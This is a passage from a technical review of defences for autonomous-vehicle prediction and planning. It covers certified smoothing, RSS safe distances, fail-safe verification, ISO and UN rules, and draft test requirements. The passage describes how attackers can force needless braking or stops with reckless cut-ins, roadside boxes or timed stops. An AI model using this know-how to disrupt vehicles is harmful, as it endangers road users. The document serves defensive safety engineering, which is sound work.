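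Smoothing reduces the error under attack by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. Trajectron++'s ordinary error on roundabouts nearly tripled, though it was still small, despite the abstract's claim that smoothing does not compromise ordinary accuracy. Poorly chosen noise can also increase the error under attack. Strong noise on the controls raised Trajectron++'s error under the weakest roundabout attack from 5.0 m to 10.6 m. Training with the noise helped this predictor much more, and with mild noise on the controls, its error under the strongest attack fell to 1.10 m.

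The attack maximised "the prediction model's" error, and this wording leaves it unclear whether the search accounted for the smoothing. If it did not, these gains overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the defence. The evaluation measured errors under particular attacks and left guarantees to future work.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a model's output stays within a stated bound for every input change up to a stated size, including changes no attacker has thought of yet. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) used randomised smoothing to obtain such proofs for pedestrian trajectory prediction.

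For each predicted coordinate, the defence takes the median of 100 noisy forecasts. Let R be the largest change to the history that the certificate covers, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the 100 original values are sorted from lowest to highest, any change up to R must leave the median between the values found at fractions Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) of the way through the list.

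With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, R/σ is 0.5 and the two shares are 31% and 69%, so the certified range runs from about the 31st to the 69th of the 100 sorted values. If these lie 0.4 m to the left and 0.5 m to the right of the median, no input change of up to 0.1 m can move the smoothed forecast outside this range. However, the theorem applies to the exact distribution, which the 100 samples only estimate.

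The group tested three predictors on forecasts 4.8 seconds ahead and certified changes of up to 0.1 m. Smoothing had little effect on ordinary accuracy. For the predictor EqMotion, FDE rose from 1.12 m to 1.14 m, but the largest final error that the certificate allowed averaged 2.07 m. Filtering out some of the noise before prediction tightened the bounds. At an FDE of 1.2 m, it reduced the distance from the forecast to the edge of the range from 1.20 m to 0.78 m. A graphics card computed all 100 forecasts in under a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for use on the road.

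Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, turned the calculation round. They set the largest acceptable forecast error and then worked out how much change to the history a smoothed predictor could withstand. For a given recording, they count the noisy histories that lead to acceptable forecasts and take a cautious lower estimate, p, of the true share. The certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

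where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. With σ = 0.3 m and 1,000 noisy histories, all of them acceptable, p is about 0.9924 and R is 0.3 × 2.43 = 0.73 m. No recording can receive a larger radius with these settings.

The strictest test required nearly all of a model's possible forecasts to be acceptable, not just the best one. The table gives certified radii for one pedestrian in ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings.

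| Predictor | Average error allowed: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | None | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
| MemoNet | None | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

One pedestrian is far too few to rank the models. The group repeated the test for one predictor on the Stanford Drone Dataset, where the radii were 4.4 to 7.3 pixels, but a pixel has no fixed size on the ground.

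A separate test on 500 samples from each dataset measured the effect on accuracy. On ETH/UCY, at the highest noise level of 1 m, Trajectron++'s ADE fell slightly, from 0.29 m to 0.26 m, while MemoNet's rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m. These scores use whichever of 20 forecasts came closest to the pedestrian's actual path, and a car on the road has no way to identify that forecast in advance.

The certified radius limits the square root of the sum of all the squared shifts, so a radius of 0.73 m cannot be compared directly with an attack that shifts positions by 0.2 m. If an attacker shifts each of the eight observed positions equally, a radius of 0.73 m allows only 0.73 / √8 = 0.26 m each, and a radius of 0.17 m allows 6 cm. In the earlier certificate, a total of 0.1 m over nine positions allows about 3 cm each. An attack that moves all eight positions by 1 m has a total size of 2.8 m, which far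 exceeds every radius in the table. None of these certificates concerns cars, whose speeds and predictors differ.

### Why a certified forecast is not a certified plan

A certificate of this kind bounds the forecast error, or how far the forecast moves, when the history changes by at most R. It does not cover the resulting plan. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, but the forecast places them on the pavement, 1.5 m from where they will be. If the certificate allows an error of 2 m, that forecast is within the limit, yet a planner that relies on it may not brake.

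A cautious planner could avoid every position that the certificate allows, but it might stop too often. If a pedestrian's forecast runs 0.6 m outside the lane and the certified range extends 1 m on each side, the range covers 0.4 m of the lane. The planner would then slow down for someone walking along the pavement. Bahari and colleagues measured a similar effect in crowds, where a neighbour's actual path touched a pedestrian's single forecast in 9% to 11% of cases but entered the certified range in 49% to 57%.

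The *TrajRS* certificate, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, has two further limits. It can certify forecasts on recorded data but not a forecast that a car is making now, because deciding whether a forecast is acceptable requires the pedestrian's true future. The theorem also guarantees only that at least half of the noisy forecasts remain acceptable after an attack, and does not separately bound the single path chosen to represent them.

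### A safe distance that needs no forecast

A safety check is a separate component that vetoes or replaces any planned trajectory that breaks a fixed rule. The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash, but it does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it.

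For two cars travelling in the same direction, RSS asks how far back the rear car must be if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The minimum distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may still accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder. It also assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max.

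Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the response time and another 0.25 m if it accelerates. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

which is about a two-second gap. More than half of it comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front one. If the rear car could guarantee 8 m/s² as well, 12.8 m would be enough.

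If the front car slows down and the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the same-direction rules with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. It also translates the verified model into simulation code, with monitors that measure how closely the simulated car matches the model.

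### How a cut-in forces the car to brake

RSS treats a cut-in differently. Suppose a car in the next lane, 25 m ahead of the ego vehicle, starts to move into the ego vehicle's lane, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The cars are already too close lengthwise, so only the sideways distance keeps them safe. RSS therefore requires the other car to stop moving over and the ego vehicle not to move towards it. If the other driver continues, a further rule requires the ego vehicle to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another, and to restore a safe distance. If it has no free lane to move into, it must brake.

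If the ego vehicle reacts after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², the gap grows and the required distance shrinks until the two are equal, after about 0.7 seconds of braking and at a speed of 17.3 m/s. After a cut-in at 10 m, the vehicle has to brake for about 1.3 seconds and loses 5.3 m/s (19 km/h). An attacker who is willing to drive recklessly can therefore slow the vehicle repeatedly without misleading any of its software.

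RSS offers protection against adversarial trajectories because its distances depend on present positions and speeds and on fixed limits to what each car may do next. A path that distorts the learned forecast does not change the 40.4 m distance. RSS also ignores small sideways movements if the car soon returns to its line. However, the formal definition relies on the car's later positions, which a system on the road has to estimate.

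This protection works against attacks that hide a danger. For example, the check can overrule a planner that follows too closely because of a false forecast. But if a false forecast makes the planner brake for an imaginary lane change, the plan mostly satisfies RSS, since the rear car is responsible for keeping its distance. RSS limits how hard a front car may brake when another is too close behind. With b_max at 8 m/s², this limit would forbid the 12 m/s² stop that the attack on Apollo's planning logic produced, but still allow an unnecessary stop at 8 m/s².

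### Keeping an escape route ready

Another approach allows the planner to propose any plan, provided the car always has an escape manoeuvre that has been proven safe. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) tested an early form of this on a real car at Carnegie Mellon University. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) argued for checking each plan during the drive, because nobody can test every traffic situation in advance.

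Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the procedure in detail. In each planning cycle, the system does the following:

1. An ordinary planner proposes an intended trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier calculates every place that each road user could occupy at each moment while obeying traffic law.
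3. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car could still avoid all those places.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable area.
5. The car may follow the intended trajectory up to that point only if both parts pass the check. If the next cycle produces no new verified plan, the car continues with the previous one, including its escape.

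The short first part matters because the set of possible positions grows quickly. A car travelling at 20 m/s that might brake at 8 m/s² could be 4 m behind its expected position after one second and 16 m behind after two. Verifying a whole six-second plan against such large sets would reject many sensible manoeuvres. With this method, the car needs to verify only the next stretch of road and one escape manoeuvre.

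Suppose an attacker's path makes the predictor expect the vehicle to continue straight when it is about to change lanes. The planner may ignore the lane change, but the verifier has already accounted for every lawful way to make it, so the escape route still works when the vehicle moves over.

The group tested the method on a BMW 7-series, including with random steering and acceleration commands instead of a sensible plan. It also studied how often the verifier intervened in recorded city traffic, and concluded that the method could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. The road users in the recordings weren't trying to provoke the car, so the verifier could intervene more often under attack.

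In 2020, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* named this guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever lawful manoeuvres other people make. Its tests again covered critical situations in city traffic. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) built the idea into a system that chooses between several driving behaviours. Each behaviour must supply a plan and a fail-safe trajectory, which the system can use if something fails or the situation becomes too risky.

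The verifier doesn't depend on how a plan was made, so it could also check plans from an end-to-end planner. In the DERAIL tests, it could have rejected a path through a known vehicle if the vehicle's position came from data the attacker had not altered.

### What the guarantees assume

Both methods need correct object data. The check will approve a plan that hits a pedestrian if perception misses them, and it will require braking for a false vehicle created by mirrors. Smaller errors also matter, since overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s in the RSS example shortens the calculated distance by about 2.6 m. The cardboard that made a parked Tesla seem to have moved could give a safety check the same false position it gave the predictor.

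Pek and Althoff can include stated measurement errors in their calculation, but they assume the car detects each obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. This guards well against random faults, but it helps less if one attack can deceive both systems.

The guarantees also hold only if other road users stay within assumed limits. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the example is 45.4 m, so a car following at 40.4 m could hit it. With no limit on braking, the formula assumes the front car can stop instantly and requires 65.4 m. The RSS paper acknowledges the trade-off between covering more cases and keeping traffic moving, and asks regulators to set the values.

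Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules, which they may not. Their own method initially assumes that other drivers obey the law, but it can adjust when one visibly breaks it. An attacker who cuts in illegally at the last moment may leave the car no escape under either method. The safety proof then helps investigators establish who was at fault, but it does not protect the passengers.

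Neither method requires the car to make progress. The Autoware car that stopped for two cardboard boxes did not endanger anyone in front of it, and a check for collisions alone would not have made it move.

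## Assigning robustness to planning: the argument and its limits

Developers who divide a safety requirement among modules often allow perception to miss its target occasionally, because they expect planning to catch the error. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that perception misreports another road user in one encounter out of 10,000, and that planning fails to catch one such error in 100. Together these give

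1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

or one uncaught error in a million encounters. The credit for planning saves a great deal of testing. To show with 95% confidence that perception fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If perception had to meet the one-in-a-million target alone, the same demonstration would take about three million.

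The multiplication is valid only if the 1/100 applies to the errors that reach the planner. A developer may have measured it on something else, such as ordinary drives or random errors added in a simulator.

### An attacker picks the errors that get through

An attacker with a copy of the software can try errors at random on a computer until the planner misses one. If the planner misses one error in 100, the chance that it catches all of 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The attacker then uses only an error that worked in these trials to attack vehicles on the road. The planner will miss that error almost every time, although weather, the victim's position in its lane and differences between software versions will spoil some attempts.

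The stop-sign tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues come close to measuring this change. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs once the group designed the patterns for the whole car.

The total rate of uncaught errors is then roughly

1/1,000,000 + a × s × q

where a is the share of encounters in which someone attacks, s is the chance that the attack produces the intended perception error, and q is the chance that planning fails to catch it. If s is 0.5 and q is 0.9, an attack in one encounter out of 450,000 is enough to double the total. A fleet with a million encounters a day would reach that level with about two attacks a day. Nobody has a reliable value for a, and past incidents are a poor guide to it, because a method that works can spread quickly once someone posts it online.

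### Why the two failures are not independent

Prediction uses perception's output, so a perception error changes the planner's own chance of failing. In the cardboard tests by Lou, Zhu and colleagues, prediction enlarged a small position error. Zhang and colleagues found in their 2025 review of sensor attacks that prediction could also make a spoofed lidar detection more dangerous.

The failures can also share a cause. Suppose that it rains in 1% of encounters, and that rain degrades both the detections and the forecasts made from them:

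| Weather | Share of encounters | Perception fails | Planning would miss the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5 |
| Dry | 99% | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 124 |

Averaged over all encounters, perception still fails once in 10,000 and planning would still miss one error in 100. But both now fail together about 10.4 times in a million encounters, nearly always in the rain. This is about ten times the rate given by multiplying the two probabilities. An attacker could wait for rain, which combines this problem with the previous one.

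### Stops that need no perception error

All nine flaws that PlanFuzz found appeared with correct object data. The multiplication leaves out such failures because it counts only cases that begin with a perception error. If a planner stops wrongly in one of every 50,000 encounters with correct data, that adds 20 failures per million that even perfect perception would not prevent.

Something similar may have happened on a public road. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The car requested remote help twice, but the help made matters worse. A road crew eventually came, and the trip was delayed by more than ten minutes. Wan and colleagues suspect the planner because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but Waymo has not published a cause.

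### What planning can still claim

Planning does stop some attacks. A planner that keeps replanning soon discards a forecast that was wrong only once, and in AdvDO's closed-loop tests, more than 90% of scenes ended without a collision.

Many of the attacks also assume knowledge that an outsider would struggle to obtain. For AdvDO, Cao and colleagues justify this assumption by Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Assuming such knowledge is sensible when designing defences, but the results therefore do not estimate how often a real attacker would succeed.

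A developer can therefore claim robustness from planning separately for each threat. The developer estimates q from tests in which the attacker targets the whole car, and sets q to one where nobody has tested. After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, so the developer can claim a factor of ten at most. Claiming the factor of 100 in the original argument would take about 300 runs without a failure for every threat on the list. Runs against a weak attack provide little evidence of robustness, as the first round of stop-sign tests showed.

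### What the ISO standards require

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A developer may split an ASIL D requirement between two elements that each meet a lower grade, such as ASIL B. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and an analysis must show that the two are sufficiently independent. Independence means that a failure in one element does not cause a failure in the other, and that no single cause disables both.

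Perception and planning do not fit this scheme because planning depends on perception's output. A planner cannot by itself meet a requirement to brake for pedestrians if perception has not detected the pedestrian. A second braking system with its own sensors and simple rules would fit much better. ASIL grades are also not probabilities, so they cannot be multiplied to get the combined failure rate of two ASIL B elements.

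ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It applies to a planner whose safety buffers are too wide for the road, or a predictor that mistakes a small drift for a lane change, if the result can hurt someone. Under the standard, developers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and reduce the risk from both known and unknown ones. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a developer following it has to consider boxes that a shopkeeper leaves at the roadside but not those an attacker puts there.

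ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers deliberate attacks. Under it, developers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy damage from each attack. The operational category matters most for semantic denial of service, because a car that refuses to drive has lost its main function even if nobody is hurt. The standard's examples of severe operational damage include a car that drives itself to an unintended place, which is what JackZebra causes. Developers also rate how feasible each attack is, based on factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge required. A white-box attack on a secret predictor would get a low feasibility rating, while an attack using two cardboard boxes would get a high one. But the standard is meant to protect electronic systems from compromise, and it is debatable whether a box that the sensors report correctly compromises them.

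ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on machine learning in vehicles. Under it, developers should derive safety requirements for each learned component, choose data and tests that match them, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. It would apply to a learned predictor or an end-to-end planner. It sets no numerical limit on forecast error or braking, and it is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

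### UN Regulation 155 and physical attacks

These ISO documents are voluntary, whereas UN regulations are used to approve vehicles for sale in the countries that apply them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cybersecurity, mentions ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the forerunner of ISO 21448 only in a footnote, as examples of what an approval authority's staff should know.

The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Its annex lists attacks on servers, messages, software updates, ports and stored data. One entry mentions interference with sensors, but no entry covers an object beside the road or a car that drives a misleading path. A manufacturer could therefore argue that roadside boxes are outside the regulation.

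Other passages weaken that argument. The manufacturer must assess the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk", and the possible impacts include unsafe operation and vehicle functions that stop working. An approval authority could reasonably ask why the assessment leaves out a published attack that stops the car. The annex also lists the theft of proprietary software from a vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot simply assume that its predictor will stay secret.

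Someone could also stop an automated car without attacking its planner. The new UN rules on automated driving permit remote termination, which lets an operator disable the automated driving function from a distance. A British presentation from April 2026 warned that a car might obey unauthorised requests from an operator under cyber attack. The presentation is summarised in *UN R155* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulations and the papers behind them. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer rather than a supplier.

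### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also provide evidence that the system poses "no unreasonable risk" and monitor it continuously once it is on the road, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported.

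The forum adopted the rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under one of them, a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members. More than half of the members voted in June, all in favour, so The Korea Herald's expected start date of January 2027 looks realistic.

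Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains the same rules for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, but it does not take effect automatically. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each member is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of the regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot.

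The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer could therefore include the one-in-a-million calculation in its safety case, and the approval authority would have to decide whether the evidence supports it. According to a British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

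### Where an unnecessary stop belongs

Responsibility for an unnecessary stop depends on whether someone caused it on purpose and whether it endangers anyone, and a developer may not know either in advance.

| Effect of the stop | No attacker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to people, for example on a motorway exit | ISO 21448, as an insufficient design | ISO/SAE 21434, as a safety impact |
| Delay only, for example on a quiet street | Outside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, unless there is a wider hazard | ISO/SAE 21434, as an operational impact |

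The planner's code is the same in all four cases. If separate teams handle safety and security, each may assume the stop is the other's responsibility, since the safety team can say that standing still is safe and the security team can say that nobody has broken into anything. Whether a stop is dangerous or only causes delay also depends on the location. Wan and colleagues point out that an attacker could block the road outside a fire station, where a delay can still lead to a death.

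Regulation 185 may close part of the gap, because it addresses unreasonable disruption of traffic whatever the cause. A British proposal from April 2026 would clarify that ordinary interactions are allowed even if they make others adjust their speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Its examples are joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across traffic. A car that stays stopped beside two cardboard boxes for half an hour is unlike any of these. But the guidance is still a draft, and the forum will not consider adopting it before March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

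Both teams could use the same test for unnecessary stops, since it does not depend on who put the boxes there. The requirements below take that approach. Their limits are illustrative, and a developer would have to justify different ones for its own car and roads.

### Draft requirement: braking when a neighbour drifts

> If a neighbouring vehicle stays in its own lane and shifts its path by no more than 0.2 m, the ego vehicle shall not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than it would without the shift, and any extra braking shall last no longer than 1.5 seconds.

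To test this, the developer picks 3,000 scenes at random from recorded driving in the area where the car will operate, and rebuilds them in a closed-loop simulator with traffic that reacts. Each scene runs once with the neighbour's recorded path. A search with full access to the software then looks for the altered path that causes the most extra braking, trying up to 2,000 that a real car could drive. Finally, a robot-driven car repeats the worst cases on a test track, so that the test includes real detection and tracking.

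The car passes if no scene exceeds the limits. Zero failures in 3,000 scenes would show, with 95% confidence, that this search succeeds in fewer than one scene in 1,000. The test would need six million ten-second runs, which 100 simulators could finish in about a week at normal speed.

The braking limit is there because hard braking endangers the car behind. In the earlier example of two cars 15 m apart, braking at 6 m/s² would shrink the gap by 13.5 m, but braking at 2 m/s² would shrink it by only 4.5 m.

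A planner that never brakes for its neighbours would pass this test. The developer therefore has to pair the test with scenes in which the neighbour does cut in after a similar drift, and require the ego vehicle to start braking by a stated time. The limit also has to apply to the ego vehicle's braking and not just to the forecast for the neighbour, because Cao and colleagues showed that one car's altered path can change the forecast for a different car, for instance from a right turn to a left turn.

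The requirement does not cover false sensor data, larger shifts or several attackers who drive together. It also leaves perception less room for error than the 0.2 m suggests. A real car moves 0.2 m sideways gradually, but a single bad detection can shift its detected position that far in a tenth of a second, which looks like a sideways speed of 2 m/s. Planning can be credited with handling such jumps only after a separate search that allows paths no car could drive. Even if that search finds no failures, there may be some on paths it did not try. A certificate would cover all the paths, but existing certificates bound only the forecast, not the braking.

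### Draft requirement: objects beside the road

> On a straight road with a clear lane at least 2.7 m wide, static objects entirely outside the lane shall not make the ego vehicle stop.

This is a planning invariant of the kind that PlanFuzz checks. The test gives the planner a correct list of objects in a grid of 11 × 12 × 12 = 1,584 arrangements. The lane width varies from 2.7 m to 3.7 m, and each side independently has either no box or a box 0 m to 1 m outside the lane, with both measurements varied in steps of 0.1 m. A guided search then adds bicycles, bins and other objects in less regular positions, at junctions as well as along the road.

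The car passes if it drives through every arrangement at 10 km/h or more without stopping. The minimum speed prevents a developer from passing with a car that creeps along.

A test with a widely spaced grid can miss the cases where the car stops. Under the simplified rule in Apollo 5.0, the car would have stopped in only 10 of the 1,584 arrangements, all in lanes no wider than 2.9 m. A tester who tried a few boxes beside a 3.5 m lane would have found none of these cases.

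The easiest way to pass the first run is to shrink the safety buffer, but the car could then hit something. In a second run, the tester should shift the reported objects by the largest position error allowed in perception, add the allowed errors in the car's own position and steering, and require that the car touches nothing. If the car cannot pass both runs with the same buffer, it is too wide or too imprecise for a 2.7 m lane, and its developer would have to improve the sensors or keep the car off such roads.

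The requirement does not cover pedestrians, other moving objects, bends or objects that stick out slightly into the lane. It excludes pedestrians deliberately, since a driver may have good reason to wait for someone at the kerb, but attackers can still exploit the intent rules that caused five of the nine PlanFuzz flaws. The requirement also does not apply if perception mistakes a bin for a person.

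An end-to-end planner takes no object list, so the tester would have to render the scenes as camera images or build them on a track, and could not trace a failure to one part of the network. Regulators face the same difficulty. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan noted that it is hard to see how such systems make decisions and to find the cause of an accident, and proposed discussing whether these systems need their own requirements.

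### Draft requirement: time stopped with a clear lane

> If the ego vehicle stops although its lane is clear and no traffic rule requires it to wait, it shall either continue safely or ask remote staff for help within 10 seconds, and shall not remain stopped for more than 60 seconds.

This requirement applies whatever caused the stop. Testers who know the true scene trigger 300 stops on a track or in a simulator, using boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians near crossings, drifting neighbouring vehicles and false objects. They start timing when the car is stationary and its lane is clear. Remote staff answer at once in some runs, while in others their answers arrive late or the connection is down.

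The car passes if no stop lasts more than 60 seconds when staff respond normally, and none lasts more than five minutes without staff. The second limit guards against a developer meeting the requirement by hiring only enough staff for a quiet day. Regulators are looking at the same problem, and a British paper from October 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests possible new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive.

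A time limit on stops can make the car move when waiting would be safer, as it would have been in the Cruise crash. When the limit expires, the car should therefore reassess the scene and call for help, but the timer alone must never release the brakes. Any movement should first pass the separate safety check, and a car that may have touched someone should stay where it is until a person confirms that it can move. That stop is justified, so it does not count against the limit.

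Once a car is in service, it is harder to tell whether the lane was clear. If a false object caused the stop, the car's log will show a blocked lane, and an automatic count from the log will miss the failure. Someone would have to check a sample of stops, including those the software classified as justified, against the raw sensor data.

An attacker could also stay within the 10-second limit by making the car stop for nine seconds out of every 20, which would leave it stationary 45% of the time. A cap on total unnecessary stopping time per kilometre would catch this. The requirement also does not limit how hard the car brakes before it stops, and testing one car at a time cannot show what happens when hundreds of cars request help at once.
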